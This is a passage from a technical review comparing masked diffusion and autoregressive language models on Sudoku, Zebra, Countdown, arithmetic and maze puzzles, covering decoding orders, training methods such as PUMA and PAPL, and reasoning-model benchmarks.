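which is near the point where solver programs take longest to decide whether a solution exists. The formula gives about 41 clauses for five variables and 52 for nine. With five variables the diffusion model did well and the autoregressive model was slightly behind. Both lost accuracy with seven and nine variables, and the gap between them widened. These are still tiny problems, since nine variables allow only 512 assignments and a simple program can try them all. Order matters for diffusion models here too. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* reports that a small added network which learns where to fill in next beats the common rules on both Sudoku and satisfiability.

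### Giving hard tokens more weight

The diffusion model in these experiments had a modified loss, which *Beyond Autoregression* calls multi-granularity diffusion modelling. The ordinary loss gives all the masked tokens in a damaged copy the same weight. The modified version multiplies each token's loss by

$$v = \alpha\,(1 - p)^{\beta}$$

where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the true token, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are settings. With $\beta = 2$, a token that the network predicted with a probability of 0.1 gets 81 times the weight of one that it predicted with 0.9. Training therefore concentrates on the tokens that the network still finds hard, such as the choice of numbers in the first equation.

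The researchers tested the parts separately on four-number Countdown, with the 85M model:

| Loss | Random order | Confidence decoding |
|---|---|---|
| No reweighting | 82.1% | 87.3% |
| Linear weights by noise level | 79.6% | 87.0% |
| Linear weights by noise level, plus token weights | 85.6% | 91.5% |

Token weights added about four to six points, and confidence decoding added about five to seven. Plain masked diffusion already scored 82.1% filling positions in random order, compared with 45.8% for the autoregressive model, so neither addition accounts for much of the lead. On the crossing-paths task, an autoregressive model trained with the same token weights still scored about 50% at planning distances of two or more.

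On Countdown, most of the advantage seems to come from masked training and attention in both directions, and the advantage remains even when the order is poorly chosen. The next set of experiments showed nearly the opposite.

### Harder Sudoku and Zebra puzzles

Kim and colleagues trained masked diffusion models on a different Sudoku collection and on Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses a list of clues to work out facts such as who lives in which house and who owns the zebra. Their autoregressive baselines included a much stronger one, trained on data that gave a suitable solving order for each puzzle.

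| Model | Sudoku | Hard Sudoku | Zebra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, no order supplied | 9.73% | not reported | 80.31% |
| Autoregressive, solving order supplied | 87.18% | 32.57% | 91.17% |
| Diffusion, random order | 6.88% | 3.62% | 76.9% |
| Diffusion, confidence decoding | 18.51% | 9.44% | 98.5% |
| Diffusion, margin decoding | 89.49% | 49.88% | 98.3% |

The autoregressive models had 42 million parameters, while the diffusion models had 6 million for Sudoku and 19 million for Zebra puzzles. The three diffusion rows differ only in the rule for choosing which positions to fill next. With a random order, diffusion did slightly worse than the plain autoregressive model on both puzzles, so masked training gave no advantage by itself. On Sudoku, confidence decoding helped only a little. Margin decoding helped much more, because the model often gives two digits similar probabilities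 for the same cell.

Supplying the order in which to fill the cells raised the autoregressive model's score from 9.73% to 87.18%, within about two points of the best diffusion result. Most of the gap on ordinary puzzles therefore came from the choice of which cell to fill next. The autoregressive model learned this order from labelled examples, while the diffusion model derived it from its own probabilities.

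The diffusion model had a clearer lead on hard puzzles. Every training puzzle can be solved with seven fixed strategies and no backtracking. The hard set is the rest of the same collection, which needs either a strategy the models never saw or trial and error. Both models did much worse on it, but diffusion with margin decoding solved 49.88%, compared with 32.57% for the autoregressive model. Kim and colleagues believe that a model learns more from each puzzle with masked training because it has to solve many different fill-in problems, though they didn't test this separately. Small models have since improved on the hard set. *Hierarchical Continuous Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports 94.65% on ordinary puzzles and 70.73% on hard ones for CCDD, a 6M-parameter hybrid of discrete and continuous diffusion.

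### What counts as a hard Sudoku

A diffusion model with 6 million parameters and confidence decoding solved 100% of Sudoku puzzles in *Beyond Autoregression* but 18.51% in experiments by Kim and colleagues, who conclude that the earlier dataset is significantly easier. The training losses also differed, but token weights improved accuracy by only a few points, which could hardly explain a gap of more than 80 points. Sudoku scores therefore mean little without the name of the dataset and usually can't be compared across papers.

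One source of difficulty is the number of clues. *Language Modeling with Hyperspherical Flows* (2026) tested models on puzzles with 40, 35 and 30 visible digits. The table gives the share of grids that were entirely correct, with the autoregressive scores as listed in *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026):

| Model | 40 clues | 35 clues | 30 clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive, likeliest digit each time | 14.6% | 5.1% | 1.0% |
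| Masked diffusion | 92.0% | 77.1% | 30.2% |
| Duo (uniform noise) | 96.3% | 84.7% | 58.4% |

Removing ten Sudoku clues cut masked diffusion's score from 92.0% to 30.2%. The uniform-noise model held up better, perhaps because it can still change a digit after writing it. A continuous diffusion model in the *Spherical Brownian* paper did better still, scoring 83.4% with 30 clues.

The amount of training data probably matters too. The 30-clue benchmark has 48,000 training puzzles, according to *Jumping up and down* (2026). *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026) used 200,000 training grids, also with 30 clues, and its continuous model solved 99.1% of new ones, within 0.2 points of the best result in the comparison. The models and samplers differ between these papers, so the extra data may not fully explain the high accuracy, but the result shows that a small diffusion model can solve 30-clue puzzles.

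### Sudoku-Extreme

Counting clues is a crude measure, since a puzzle with few clues can still yield to simple deductions. Sudoku-Extreme, a collection that several 2026 papers use, instead rates puzzles by how often a solver program has to backtrack, as *Efficient Reasoning with Flow Language Models* (2026) explains. Yu and colleagues trained models on 3.8 million of its puzzles:

| Model | Parameters | Puzzles solved |
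|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive (fine-tuned LLaMA) | 13B | 1.6% |
| Masked diffusion with token weights | 6M | 12.3% |
| Masked diffusion that passes extra information between steps | 6M | 24.1% |
| Uniform-noise diffusion | 6M | 65.5% |
| Draft refinement (their own method) | 6M | 93.9% |

The masked model with token weights uses the method that scored 100% on Sudoku in *Beyond Autoregression*, but here it solved only about one puzzle in eight, despite training on 38 times as many puzzles. It still did better than LLaMA.

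Rozonover, Minniti and colleagues (2026), in *Learned Relay Representations for Forward-Thinking Discrete Diffusion Models*, got a similar result. Their plain masked model, with about 7 million parameters, solved 19 to 20% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles, averaged over three training runs. They also used a solver that records its strategies to pick out the puzzles that need advanced deductions but no backtracking. The plain model solved only 32 to 36% of those, so it misses many deductions in addition to being unable to search.

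Part of the problem may be that a masked model discards its internal calculations, or hidden states, after each step and keeps only the digits it has written. When Rozonover and colleagues let the network pass its hidden states to the next step and trained it to make them useful, the score rose to about 62% on all puzzles and 73–76% on the deduction-only ones. The improved model also needed about half as many passes.

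Plain masked diffusion models can also go wrong by filling in a cell too early, because they can't change the digit later. *Hierarchical Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), which used a different set of hard puzzles, trained a model on labels that separate cells solvable by repeated deduction from those that need search. This model solved 287 puzzles that plain masked diffusion got wrong in all three training runs. In 45.6% of them, the plain model had filled in a cell that needed search early, while the new model filled it in later, when fewer digits were possible.

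Uniform noise lets a model revise tokens it has already filled in, which may explain why a uniform-noise model scored 65.5% on Sudoku-Extreme. That advantage didn't carry over to 30×30 mazes, where the same kind of model solved none and masked diffusion with token weights solved 10.4%. Yu and colleagues suspect that the uniform-noise loss puts most of the weight on nearly clean sequences, so the model gets little training on starting from pure noise.

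Their own method also trains on randomly replaced digits but drops the usual diffusion sampler. It starts with a random grid and drafts a solution by predicting every cell at once. The network then scores the draft by how well each digit fits the clues and the other digits. The sampler replaces some digits with random ones, makes a new draft, and keeps it only if it scores better. When the researchers made the sampler accept every new draft, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 93.9% to 68.6%. Starting each round from a fresh random grid and keeping the best-scoring draft gave 77.0%. So a good part of the final accuracy comes from a simple search added to the network. The same method reached 44.4% on five-number Countdown, with 6 million parameters.

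Models that are neither autoregressive nor diffusion can also do well on these puzzles. Two small recurrent networks, HRM and TRM, repeatedly update their internal state before giving a final grid. After training on only 1,000 puzzles, HRM solved 55.0% of Sudoku-Extreme and TRM solved 74.7%. Both scored far higher than any of the masked models that Yu and colleagues trained on 3.8 million puzzles. Yu and colleagues caution that results from so few examples may depend largely on how well the architecture happens to suit Sudoku.

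## Can a diffusion model find a good order in which to fill in its answer?

A masked diffusion model can fill in its answer in any order, but it isn't trained to choose a good one, because its training loss treats good and bad orders alike. On Kim and colleagues' Sudoku puzzles, changing only the order raised the same network's score from 6.88% to 89.49%.

### One loss for every order

Take "Anna moved to Rome in May" again, damaged to "Anna □ to □ in □". One of the network's tasks here is to predict "moved" from the three visible words. A model that wrote the sentence one word at a time would face exactly this task if it wrote "Anna", "to" and "in" first (in any of 6 orders), then "moved", then the last two words (in either order). That happens in 12 of the 720 possible orders. In general, with $m$ of $L$ tokens masked, the share of orders that lead to a particular prediction task is

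$$\frac{(L-m)!\,(m-1)!}{L!}$$

The masked loss gives the task the same weight. At masking rate $t$, this exact set of gaps comes up with probability $t^m(1-t)^{L-m}$, and the loss divides by $t$. Averaging over all values of $t$ gives

$$\int_0^1 \frac{1}{t}\,t^{m}(1-t)^{L-m}\,dt = \frac{(L-m)!\,(m-1)!}{L!}$$

This is why the masked loss equals an average over all orders:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{L} -\log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(j)} \mid x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(j-1)}\big)\right]$$

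Here $\pi$ is an order drawn at random, and the sum is the loss from predicting the tokens one at a time in that order.

For a Sudoku with 50 empty cells, a diffusion model that can fill them in any order has $50 \times 2^{49}$ prediction tasks, or about 28 quadrillion, compared with 50 for a model with a fixed order. The diffusion model is trained on only a tiny fraction of these tasks and has to generalise to the rest.

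Kim and colleagues trained autoregressive models on web text whose tokens they had shuffled, using one fixed shuffle per model. For the same amount of computation, models trained on a fully random order predicted the text worse than left-to-right models. Models whose shuffles stayed closer to the natural order did better than those with a fully random order. A masked model has to learn all of these orders with one set of weights.

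### Gaps that are too hard to fill

Some of these tasks may be too hard for any practical network. Kim and colleagues show this for artificial data with two kinds of tokens. Latent tokens are random and independent of one another, and each observation token depends on a few of the latent ones. For example, the latent tokens could assign one of five colours to each of many points, and each observation token could record whether two particular points differ in colour.

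Such a sequence is easy to write if the latent tokens come first, because the model can pick the colours at random and then compare pairs. Masked training also includes the reverse task, in which the network must infer all the colours from a few visible observations. This is called a planted constraint problem because the data contain a hidden solution that satisfies all the constraints.

How hard it is to infer the colours depends on how many observations are visible. Suppose each observation is a constraint that two points have different colours. If there are few constraints, they reveal almost nothing about the colours. If there are many, an efficient algorithm called belief propagation can recover much of the colouring by passing probability estimates back and forth between points and constraints. The problem is hard in between, when each point appears in about 13.2 to 16 constraints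 on average. In that range, the constraints contain more information about the colours than any known efficient algorithm can extract.

Kim and colleagues prove that random masking falls in such a range with a probability that doesn't approach zero as sequences get longer. This happens only in a narrow band of masking rates close to 100%, but a model that writes a sequence from scratch starts by passing through those rates.

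The result depends on the 1RSB cavity prediction, a conjecture from statistical physics that no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size) can do as well in the hard range as the available information allows. Simulations on a related problem with 10,000 latent tokens were consistent with the conjecture. Belief propagation stayed at a good solution when it started from the true answer, but didn't find one from a random start. Kim and colleagues also give an example based on noisy parity checks, which relies on a different hardness assumption, so the general conclusion doesn't depend on a single conjecture. Neither example shows that Sudoku or ordinary text contains gaps of this kind.

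A small experiment shows that a good order can avoid hard gaps. The researchers trained networks with 19 million parameters on sequences in which each observation token records whether three latent tokens are all equal. They measured accuracy on the observation tokens, where simple guessing scores 75%. With 25 latent and 275 observation tokens, accuracy rose from 78.06% in random order to 93.76% with margin decoding. With 100 latent and 200 observation tokens, it rose from 62.84% to 88.91%.

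### Why order matters only for imperfect models

A perfect model that fills in one token at a time would produce the same distribution of answers whatever order it used, because the chain rule holds for any order. Order matters for a real network because it predicts some tokens badly, and the order determines which predictions it has to make.

Hong, An and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Discrete Diffusion Unmasking Policies Beyond Explicit Reference Policies*, use a small Zebra puzzle to show why the order matters. Robert and Tom live in separate houses, and one likes pizza while the other likes hamburgers. The clues are that Robert lives in the first house and that Tom likes pizza. To fill in the name for the first house, a model only has to read the first clue. If it starts with the food for that house instead, it has to work out that Tom lives in the second house, so pizza belongs there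 and hamburgers are left for Robert.

A sampler can't see how many deductions a gap requires, so it uses the network's probabilities as a guide. Suppose the network gives these probabilities for two empty Sudoku cells:

| Cell | Likeliest digit | Second likeliest | Confidence | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 (0.48) | 7 (0.46) | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| B | 2 (0.45) | 9 (0.15) | 0.45 | 0.30 |

Confidence decoding fills A first, while margin decoding fills B first. Kim and colleagues argue for margin decoding because 4 and 7 are almost equally likely in A, which the confidence score doesn't reflect. However, if the probabilities are accurate, writing 4 in A is slightly more likely to be right than writing 2 in B. The better argument for filling B first is that waiting may help more with A, since one more digit nearby could rule out 4 or 7. When only one digit can go in a cell and it has nearly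 all the probability, both rules give the cell a high score.

### The noise behind the Sudoku result

Kim and colleagues put margin decoding's lead over confidence decoding, 89.49% to 18.51%, down to near-ties like the one in cell A. *Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* found a different main cause. Kim and colleagues' sampler added random noise to the scores before ranking the cells. The later paper used the same dataset and a network of the same size, and ran each rule with and without noise:

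| Rule | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 92.63% | 18.71% |
| Margin | 92.18% | 91.53% |
| Learned order | 93.79% | 93.75% |

Without noise, confidence decoding does slightly better than margin decoding. Noise probably hurts confidence decoding more because its scores are closer together. A forced cell scores about 1 under both rules, but a cell split evenly between two digits scores 0.5 under confidence and 0 under margin. Noise can therefore push the split cell ahead of the forced one more easily under confidence decoding.

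A good order still matters a great deal, since decoding in random order solved only 7.33% of the puzzles in these experiments. But either rule can find one, and margin decoding's main advantage on these puzzles is that it tolerates noise.

This also weakens the argument that the Sudoku puzzles in *Beyond Autoregression* were much easier. That argument relied on the 18.51% result, and removing the sampler's noise closes most of the gap between that result and the earlier paper's 100%. Kim and colleagues used the same noisy sampler when they reported 9.44% for confidence decoding on hard puzzles, so that figure is probably too low as well.

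### The confidence shortcut

Confidence and margin decoding both rely on the network's confidence in a token being well founded. *The Confidence Shortcut* tests this on addition, where the carries give a natural order. In 2746 + 3258 = 6004, the last column produces a carry. The two middle columns each add up to 9, so they pass the carry along, and the first digit is 2 + 3 + 1 = 6. In 2742 + 3252 = 5994, there is no carry and the first digit is 5. A model that writes the lowest digit first can find each carry from the column it has just finished, while a model that starts with the first digit has to trace the carry through all the columns to its right.

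Long carry chains are rare because each column of a random sum adds up to 9 only one time in ten. A rule that uses only the three columns to the right therefore misses the source of the carry for about one digit in 1,000. A network can learn this shortcut and be right almost every time, so its confidence may be high even where the shortcut fails.

A transformer with 350,000 parameters was trained on 20,000 sums of two 32-digit numbers, using ordinary random masking. On sums with chains of at least 28 columns, it solved every one when it wrote the lowest digit first and 99.2% with confidence decoding. The gap was larger in LLaDA-8B, tested without further training. On 200 sums with 28-column chains, confidence decoding failed 17 times (8.5%), and lowest-digit-first decoding never failed. In 15 of the 17 failures, the digit just above the chain was wrong. The model gave those wrong digits an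 average probability of 0.96, and about half of the chain was still masked when it wrote them.

These are stress tests, and chains this long almost never occur by chance. On ordinary sums, LLaDA got 199 of 200 right with confidence decoding. On the sums with 28-column chains, confidence decoding also did much better than random order, which solved only 48.5%.

Mazes gave a similar result. The model had to label every open cell as on or off the path from start to goal. The reference order was dead-end filling, which repeatedly removes dead ends until only the path is left. On mazes whose path included a corridor of at least 60 cells, a model trained with random masking solved 93.0% with confidence decoding and 100% with dead-end filling. On mazes with a minimum corridor length of 20 to 30 cells, confidence decoding did better, solving about 99% compared with 94 to 95% for dead-end filling.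 The reference order also comes from a program that has in effect already solved the maze, so the 100% score shows what the network can do with expert guidance, but dead-end filling isn't a practical way to choose the order.

### Training towards confident orders

Standard training is spread across all possible sets of gaps, while confidence decoding encounters only a few of them. Two methods try to reduce this mismatch by focusing training on the predictions the sampler is likely to use.

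The first is PAPL, which Peng, Bezemek and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Planner Aware Path Learning in Diffusion Language Models Training*. They prove that the usual loss may no longer be a valid bound on the negative log-likelihood when an imperfect model picks positions by confidence. PAPL keeps the random masks but multiplies the loss on each masked token $i$ by

$$1 + \alpha\,\frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in M} p_j}$$

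in the common setting, where $p_i$ is the probability that the network gives to the true token, $M$ is the set of masked positions and $\alpha$ controls the strength. If two masked tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\alpha = 1$, their weights are 1.9 and 1.1. PAPL therefore favours tokens the network already finds easy, the opposite of the token weights in *Beyond Autoregression*. Peng and colleagues report a 40% relative improvement in the share of generated protein sequences that fold well, and a rise from 18.5% to 20.8% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks.

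The second, PUMA, from Kim, Geuter and colleagues (2026) in *Stop Training for the Worst*, changes which gaps the network sees. Starting from a fully masked answer, PUMA selects positions by the current network's confidence, fills them with the true tokens, and trains the network on each partial answer along the way. The choice of positions depends only on the visible tokens, so the ideal predictions stay the same. In a 125-million-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with short programs as solutions, PUMA reached the same accuracy in up to 2.3 times fewer training steps. It also sped up training on Sudoku by a factor of 1.7 and ended at 90.1%. PAPL didn't help on either task in the same paper.

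*The Confidence Shortcut* compared both methods with random masking, using the same data, network and number of updates within each task. The second column shows random masking with decoding in an order taken from a known solution procedure, such as lowest digit first. The other columns use confidence decoding.

| Task | Random masking | Random masking, known procedure | PUMA | PAPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
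| Addition, chains of 28 or more | 99.2% | 100% | 90.8% | 2.6% |
| Mazes, corridors of 60 or more | 93.0% | 100% | 67.5% | 56.0% |
| ListOps, depth 5 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 83.0% | 46.6% |
| Countdown, four numbers | 53.0% | 49.7% | 31.7% | 51.8% |
| Sudoku-Extreme, empty cells | 62.9% | 58.1% | 75.3% | 63.0% |

On long carry chains, PUMA made more than ten times as many errors as random masking. A standard test set would not have revealed this, because PUMA and PAPL both scored 99.9% on ordinary sums. In 32.9% of the cases examined, PUMA wrote the digit above the chain before any digit in the chain, compared with 0.2% for random masking. In all 751 of those cases, PUMA predicted the carry from that digit's own column. The prediction happened to be right 441 times and was wrong 310 times.

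Writing the lowest digit first brought PUMA back to 100%, so it could still do the arithmetic. PAPL reached only 3.0% in that order, which suggests that its network never properly learned the harder predictions. A stronger setting of PAPL ($\alpha = 5$) failed even on ordinary sums. A PUMA network about 26 times larger did worse on the longest chains, at 73.0%. Letting it rewrite digits during generation didn't remove all the errors.

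ListOps consists of nested expressions such as "the larger of 7 and the smaller of 2 and 5", and the model has to write the result of every operation. The order in which it filled in its answer made little difference here. When decoding went from the innermost operations outwards, random masking scored the same as it did with confidence decoding, and PUMA's score fell to 78.2%. PUMA and PAPL therefore lowered scores mainly through their effect on training. All three methods did badly on expressions nested one level deeper than any in training, but random masking still scored highest, at 33.0%, compared with 20.3% for PUMA and 23.0% for PAPL.

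In Countdown, PUMA had the most trouble with puzzles that have many solutions. It solved 36.4% of those with at least 11 recorded solutions, while the other two methods solved 98.1%. When given half the tokens of a correct solution, PUMA could complete 99.2% of all the puzzles. Its difficulty was therefore in starting a solution, perhaps because its training concentrated on partial answers that began with whatever it was already confident about.

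Sudoku is the exception. PUMA raised the share of correct cells by 12.4 percentage points, and confidence decoding did better than two orders taken from a solver program, the better of which appears in the table. A solver sometimes tries a digit to see whether it leads to a contradiction, but a model that copies the solver's order has to commit to a digit in that cell. A confident prediction often reflects a real constraint in Sudoku, while in long additions it may reflect only a pattern that usually works.

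### Learning the order

Researchers can train a small extra network to choose the order, rather than relying on confidence, and leave the diffusion model unchanged. Hong and colleagues did this with reinforcement learning, rewarding orders that led to a correct final answer. On Sudoku, they report gains of 20.1% over random order and 11.2% over confidence decoding.

*Adaptive Order Policies for Masked Diffusion* uses ordinary supervised learning to train an extra network of about 50,000 parameters to pick positions where the diffusion model's loss is low. On the Sudoku puzzles in the noise experiment, this raised accuracy only slightly, from 92.63% with noise-free confidence decoding to 93.79%. On satisfiability problems, the gain was 0.4 percentage points.

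Some orders work better than the learned one. An "oracle" that always picked the position with the lowest true loss solved every Sudoku puzzle and 93.9% of the satisfiability problems, compared with 89.0% of the satisfiability problems for the learned order. But the oracle uses the correct answer to find that position, so it can postpone any cell that the network would get wrong. A real sampler doesn't have the correct answer, so the oracle's scores are best read as an upper limit.

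Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scheduling Thoughts*, train the extra network to look further ahead. During training, it chooses an order, the correct tokens appear in that order, and its reward is the total log probability that the frozen diffusion model gave them:

$$R(x, \pi) = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \log p_\theta\big(x_{\pi(j)} \mid x_{\pi(1)}, \dots, x_{\pi(j-1)}\big)$$

This reward is the sum that the masked loss averages over all orders, with the sign reversed. The extra network is trained to find the orders that make it highest. Filling a slightly uncertain position now can be a good choice if it makes many later positions easy to fill. For a perfect diffusion model, the reward would be the same for every order, so the extra network would have nothing to learn.

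A Sudoku model with 1 billion parameters reached 91.8% accuracy with the learned order, compared with 82.0% with the best fixed rule. Fine-tuning the diffusion model along the learned orders raised accuracy to 97.5%. With LLaDA-8B, the method raised accuracy from 64% to 76% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 39.5% to 41% on MBPP programming tasks. Xu and colleagues also found that expert-designed orders can be poor for an imperfect model, which agrees with the solver results on Sudoku-Extreme.

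For large models, learned orders can also save time. Sakurai, Xu and Yoon (2026), in *What Makes a Good Unmasking Policy?*, compared designs for an extra network that selects which tokens LLaDA-8B can safely write together. On GSM8K, with answers of up to 256 tokens, a network given only the confidence scores needed 52.9 passes to keep 98% of the accuracy of one-at-a-time confidence decoding, while one also given the model's hidden states needed 42.1. Adding the margin to the confidence scores gave no consistent benefit.

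Their training labels also show that a correct token can be written too early. Earlier methods trained the extra network to accept any prediction that matched the final answer. Sakurai and colleagues found that 28.7% of these predictions, if written immediately, led to a partial answer that never occurred in the original run. Although the token was correct, writing it early changed the input for the model's next predictions.

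Hidden states may hold information about order that confidence misses. *The Confidence Shortcut* trained a linear score on the hidden states to pick out digits whose carry the model could already work out from the neighbouring column. Choosing positions by this score raised LLaDA's correct answers from 165 to 179 out of 180 long-chain sums, and PUMA's from 141 to 180. It lowered those of the small model trained with random masking from 175 to 167.

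## Would an autoregressive model do as well with reasoning steps or different training?

In most of these puzzle studies, the autoregressive models write the answer without reasoning steps and in an order the researchers fixed in advance. The architecture doesn't require either restriction. An autoregressive model can write reasoning steps first, and it can fill a grid in any order if it names each cell before giving the digit.

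### Filling cells in a solver's order

Shah, Dikkala and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Language Modeling Can Elicit Search and Reasoning Capabilities on Logic Puzzles*, trained a model that writes each Sudoku cell as three tokens, for the row, the column and the digit. The model still generates tokens from left to right, but it can fill in cells out of order. On the earlier 4×4 puzzle, such a model could begin with "1 3 3", which puts the forced 3 in row 1, column 3, and fill in the top left corner later.

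The researchers trained the same 42-million-parameter network on 1.8 million ordinary Sudoku puzzles and changed only the order in which the training text listed the cells:

| Order of cells in training | Correct cells | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Random | about 52% | about 1% |
| Row by row | 58.64% | 7.2% |
| Solver's order | 94.23% | 87.18% |
| Solver's order, with beam search (width 5) | 98.03% | 94.21% |

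The solver is a program that uses seven strategies familiar to human players and tries the easier ones first. The training text records which cells the solver filled and when, but not which strategies it used. Five of the seven never fill a cell and only rule out digits, so the network has to learn those deductions without seeing them. It apparently does, because Shah and colleagues could recover from the network's internal activations which digits were still possible in a cell.

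The architecture and the loss stayed the same, so next-token prediction doesn't by itself prevent a model from learning Sudoku. The model needed information about which cell to solve next. This is still expert help, though much less than a full written explanation.

The model got 94.23% of cells right and completed 87.18% of grids. If its errors were independent, it would complete only about 5% of grids with 50 empty cells. It does better because errors cluster, as one wrong digit tends to be followed by others. Most errors start with the choice of cell. When the solver chose each cell and the model supplied only the digit, 99.02% of the digits were correct.

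Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial solutions and extending all of them, so the model doesn't have to commit to one cell straight away. Kim and colleagues' diffusion model narrowly beat the 87.18% that the autoregressive model scored without beam search. With beam search, the autoregressive model is about level with the best small diffusion models on these puzzles.

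As Kim and colleagues emphasise, diffusion models still have the advantage of finding an order without a solver's help. A solver can provide an order only for problems that someone already knows how to solve step by step, and Shah and colleagues had to leave out every puzzle their solver couldn't finish.

A second reply is that diffusion models write shorter answers, though shorter answers don't necessarily take less computation. A puzzle with 50 empty cells takes 150 output tokens in Shah and colleagues' format, compared with 50 in a plain grid. If it stores earlier results, the autoregressive model processes each of its 243 tokens once, including 93 for the clues. A masked model that fills one cell per pass processes all 81 cells 50 times, or 4,050 cells. Multiplying these counts by the number of parameters gives a rough measure of computation, which is 10 billion for the 42M-parameter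 autoregressive model and 24 billion for a 6M-parameter diffusion model. Filling several cells per pass would reduce the diffusion model's computation, while beam search increases the autoregressive model's. Shah and colleagues put that increase at the square of the beam width, which is a factor of 25 here.

### Writing out the search

A solver's order works for puzzles that need no guessing. For other problems, an autoregressive model can learn to write out a search, including its mistakes. Stream of Search, a 2024 method, turns a search program's steps into text and trains a model to continue such text. The text records each attempt, what remains to work with afterward, and each return to an earlier point.

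In a Countdown puzzle with the numbers 16, 4, 40 and 51 and a target of 87, a model that writes out its search might start with 51 − 40 = 11 and 16 × 4 = 64. Since 11 and 64 can't make 87, it could start again with 16 ÷ 4 = 4 and 40 + 51 = 91, then reach the target with 91 − 4 = 87. The model can recover from the bad first equation this way without ever deleting a token, whereas a model that writes only the solution has to avoid that equation.

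How much this helps depends on the task. Search records more than tripled an autoregressive model's score on large mazes, but on four-number Countdown, a model using them still scored far below diffusion. The records can also become very long, and a model that imitates a search program copies its inefficiency.

### Reasoning models

Modern reasoning models write long chains of thought without needing a solver's records for each type of puzzle, but they have improved more slowly on Sudoku than on other tasks. In 2024, Shah and colleagues tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 3,000 Sudoku puzzles, giving them four solved examples before each one. Neither model solved any of the puzzles, and both got about 10% of the cells right, which is close to guessing.

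*Sudoku-Bench* (Seely, Imajuku and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 100 puzzles, most of them variants with extra rules, such as lines along which the digits must increase. The best model, OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort, solved 14% in a single response without tools. Most of its successes were on 4×4 grids, and it solved only 2.9% of the 9×9 puzzles. None of the other models solved any 9×9 puzzle that way. By March 2026, GPT-5 at high effort led on the 9×9 puzzles with 25.7%, according to the newsletter The Aggregate Digest. Small diffusion models couldn't take this test, because they have learned only the rules of the puzzles in their training data.

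A later benchmark gives clearer evidence that the reasoning itself helps. Waugh (2026), in *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, tested 51 models on 300 logic puzzles of 20 types, including 15 Sudokus. Models either gave a complete solution in one response or worked through the puzzle with a tool that checks the board and reports broken rules. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has an adjustable level of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | One response | With rule checker |
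|---|---|---|
| None | 0.33% | 0% |
| Low | 2.3% | 10.0% |
| Medium | 9.3% | 23.3% |
| High | 20.7% | 36.7% |
| Maximum | 27.0% | 56.0% |

The two columns cover different numbers of puzzles. GPT-5.2 tried 84 puzzles both with and without the checker at maximum effort, and the checker raised its score on them from 20.2% to 56.0%. So longer reasoning and outside feedback both help a lot, and a score without reasoning is a poor measure of what the model can do.

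On Sudoku alone, GPT-5.2 did best among the language models, solving 20.0% of the 15 puzzles in one response and 33.3% when runs with the checker also counted. In *Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model*, Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau (2026) compared these results with their own 7-million-parameter network, which isn't a language model and solved 97.8%. They estimate that their network costs about a tenth of a cent per puzzle, compared with $1.79 for GPT-5.2 in one response.

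That gap is only weak evidence about autoregressive generation. The small network was trained on about 780 Sudokus from the same source, while GPT-5.2 is a general model, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how many such puzzles it trained on. Waugh also didn't try to improve the prompts, and the models had to give their solutions as lists of mouse clicks. These models date from early 2026 or before, and stronger ones have come out since.

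The companies haven't published detailed designs for these models either. Researchers, including Sghaier and colleagues, usually treat them as autoregressive, but a test of a commercial product can't isolate the effect of generating text from left to right. Sghaier and colleagues also note that a model might have written code to check its answer, even in the single-response test. A model that can run code could write a Sudoku solver, and ordinary search programs solve Sudoku far better than any of these networks.

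### Training on many orders

An autoregressive model can also train on many orders, as masked diffusion models do. Shah and colleagues' random-order model, for example, learns to predict any cell from any set of filled ones. If this training explained diffusion's advantage, the model should do well once it has a good order.

Having the solver choose the cells raised the share of correct digits for Shah and colleagues' autoregressive model only from about 52% to 54.57%. Kim and colleagues' masked model gained far more from a better order. Shah and colleagues suggest that trying to fit the hard cells during training kept their model from properly learning the easy ones. That can't be the full explanation, because masked diffusion trains on the same hard cells.

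Attention may explain part of the difference. When the causal model processes a clue, it can't use any clue or digit that comes later in the text, whereas a masked model recomputes every cell on each pass using the whole grid. But the two experiments also represent the grid differently, so they don't isolate the cause. A closer comparison would use the same grid format for both models and let the autoregressive one choose which cell to fill next by its own confidence.

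Another option is to train a left-to-right model to predict several tokens ahead. Bachmann and Nagarajan tried this on star graphs by replacing the answer in the model's input with dummy tokens during training. This removes the "Clever Hans" shortcut, and they found preliminary evidence that it fixes the failure. The maze results of Nolte and colleagues also support this approach, and all of their models wrote from left to right. Left-to-right models may therefore be able to gain part of diffusion's advantage on these tasks.

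### Repeating the computation

Chains of thought and unmasking steps both run the network many times before the answer is complete. Recursive networks also do this, but without writing tokens in between. If recursive networks match diffusion models on puzzles, the repeated computation may matter more than the diffusion.

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a simpler version of the earlier HRM. For each cell, TRM stores a draft answer and a working memory, both as vectors. A two-layer network updates the memory six times and then the draft once. TRM repeats this cycle three times per round for up to 16 rounds, so it calls the network at most 336 times. It can revise every cell of the draft in each cycle, so no digit has to be fixed early.

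The best version of TRM solved 87.4% of about 423,000 new puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme. (The 74.7% mentioned earlier matches the score of a variant that uses attention.) When TRM made 6 network calls per round instead of 21, in both training and testing, it scored 73.7%.

A successor called STRM gives cleaner evidence, because the number of rounds can change while the weights stay the same. Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026), in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, replaced TRM's two stored states with one and got these results on Sudoku-Extreme:

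| Rounds at test time | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 16 | 91.2% |
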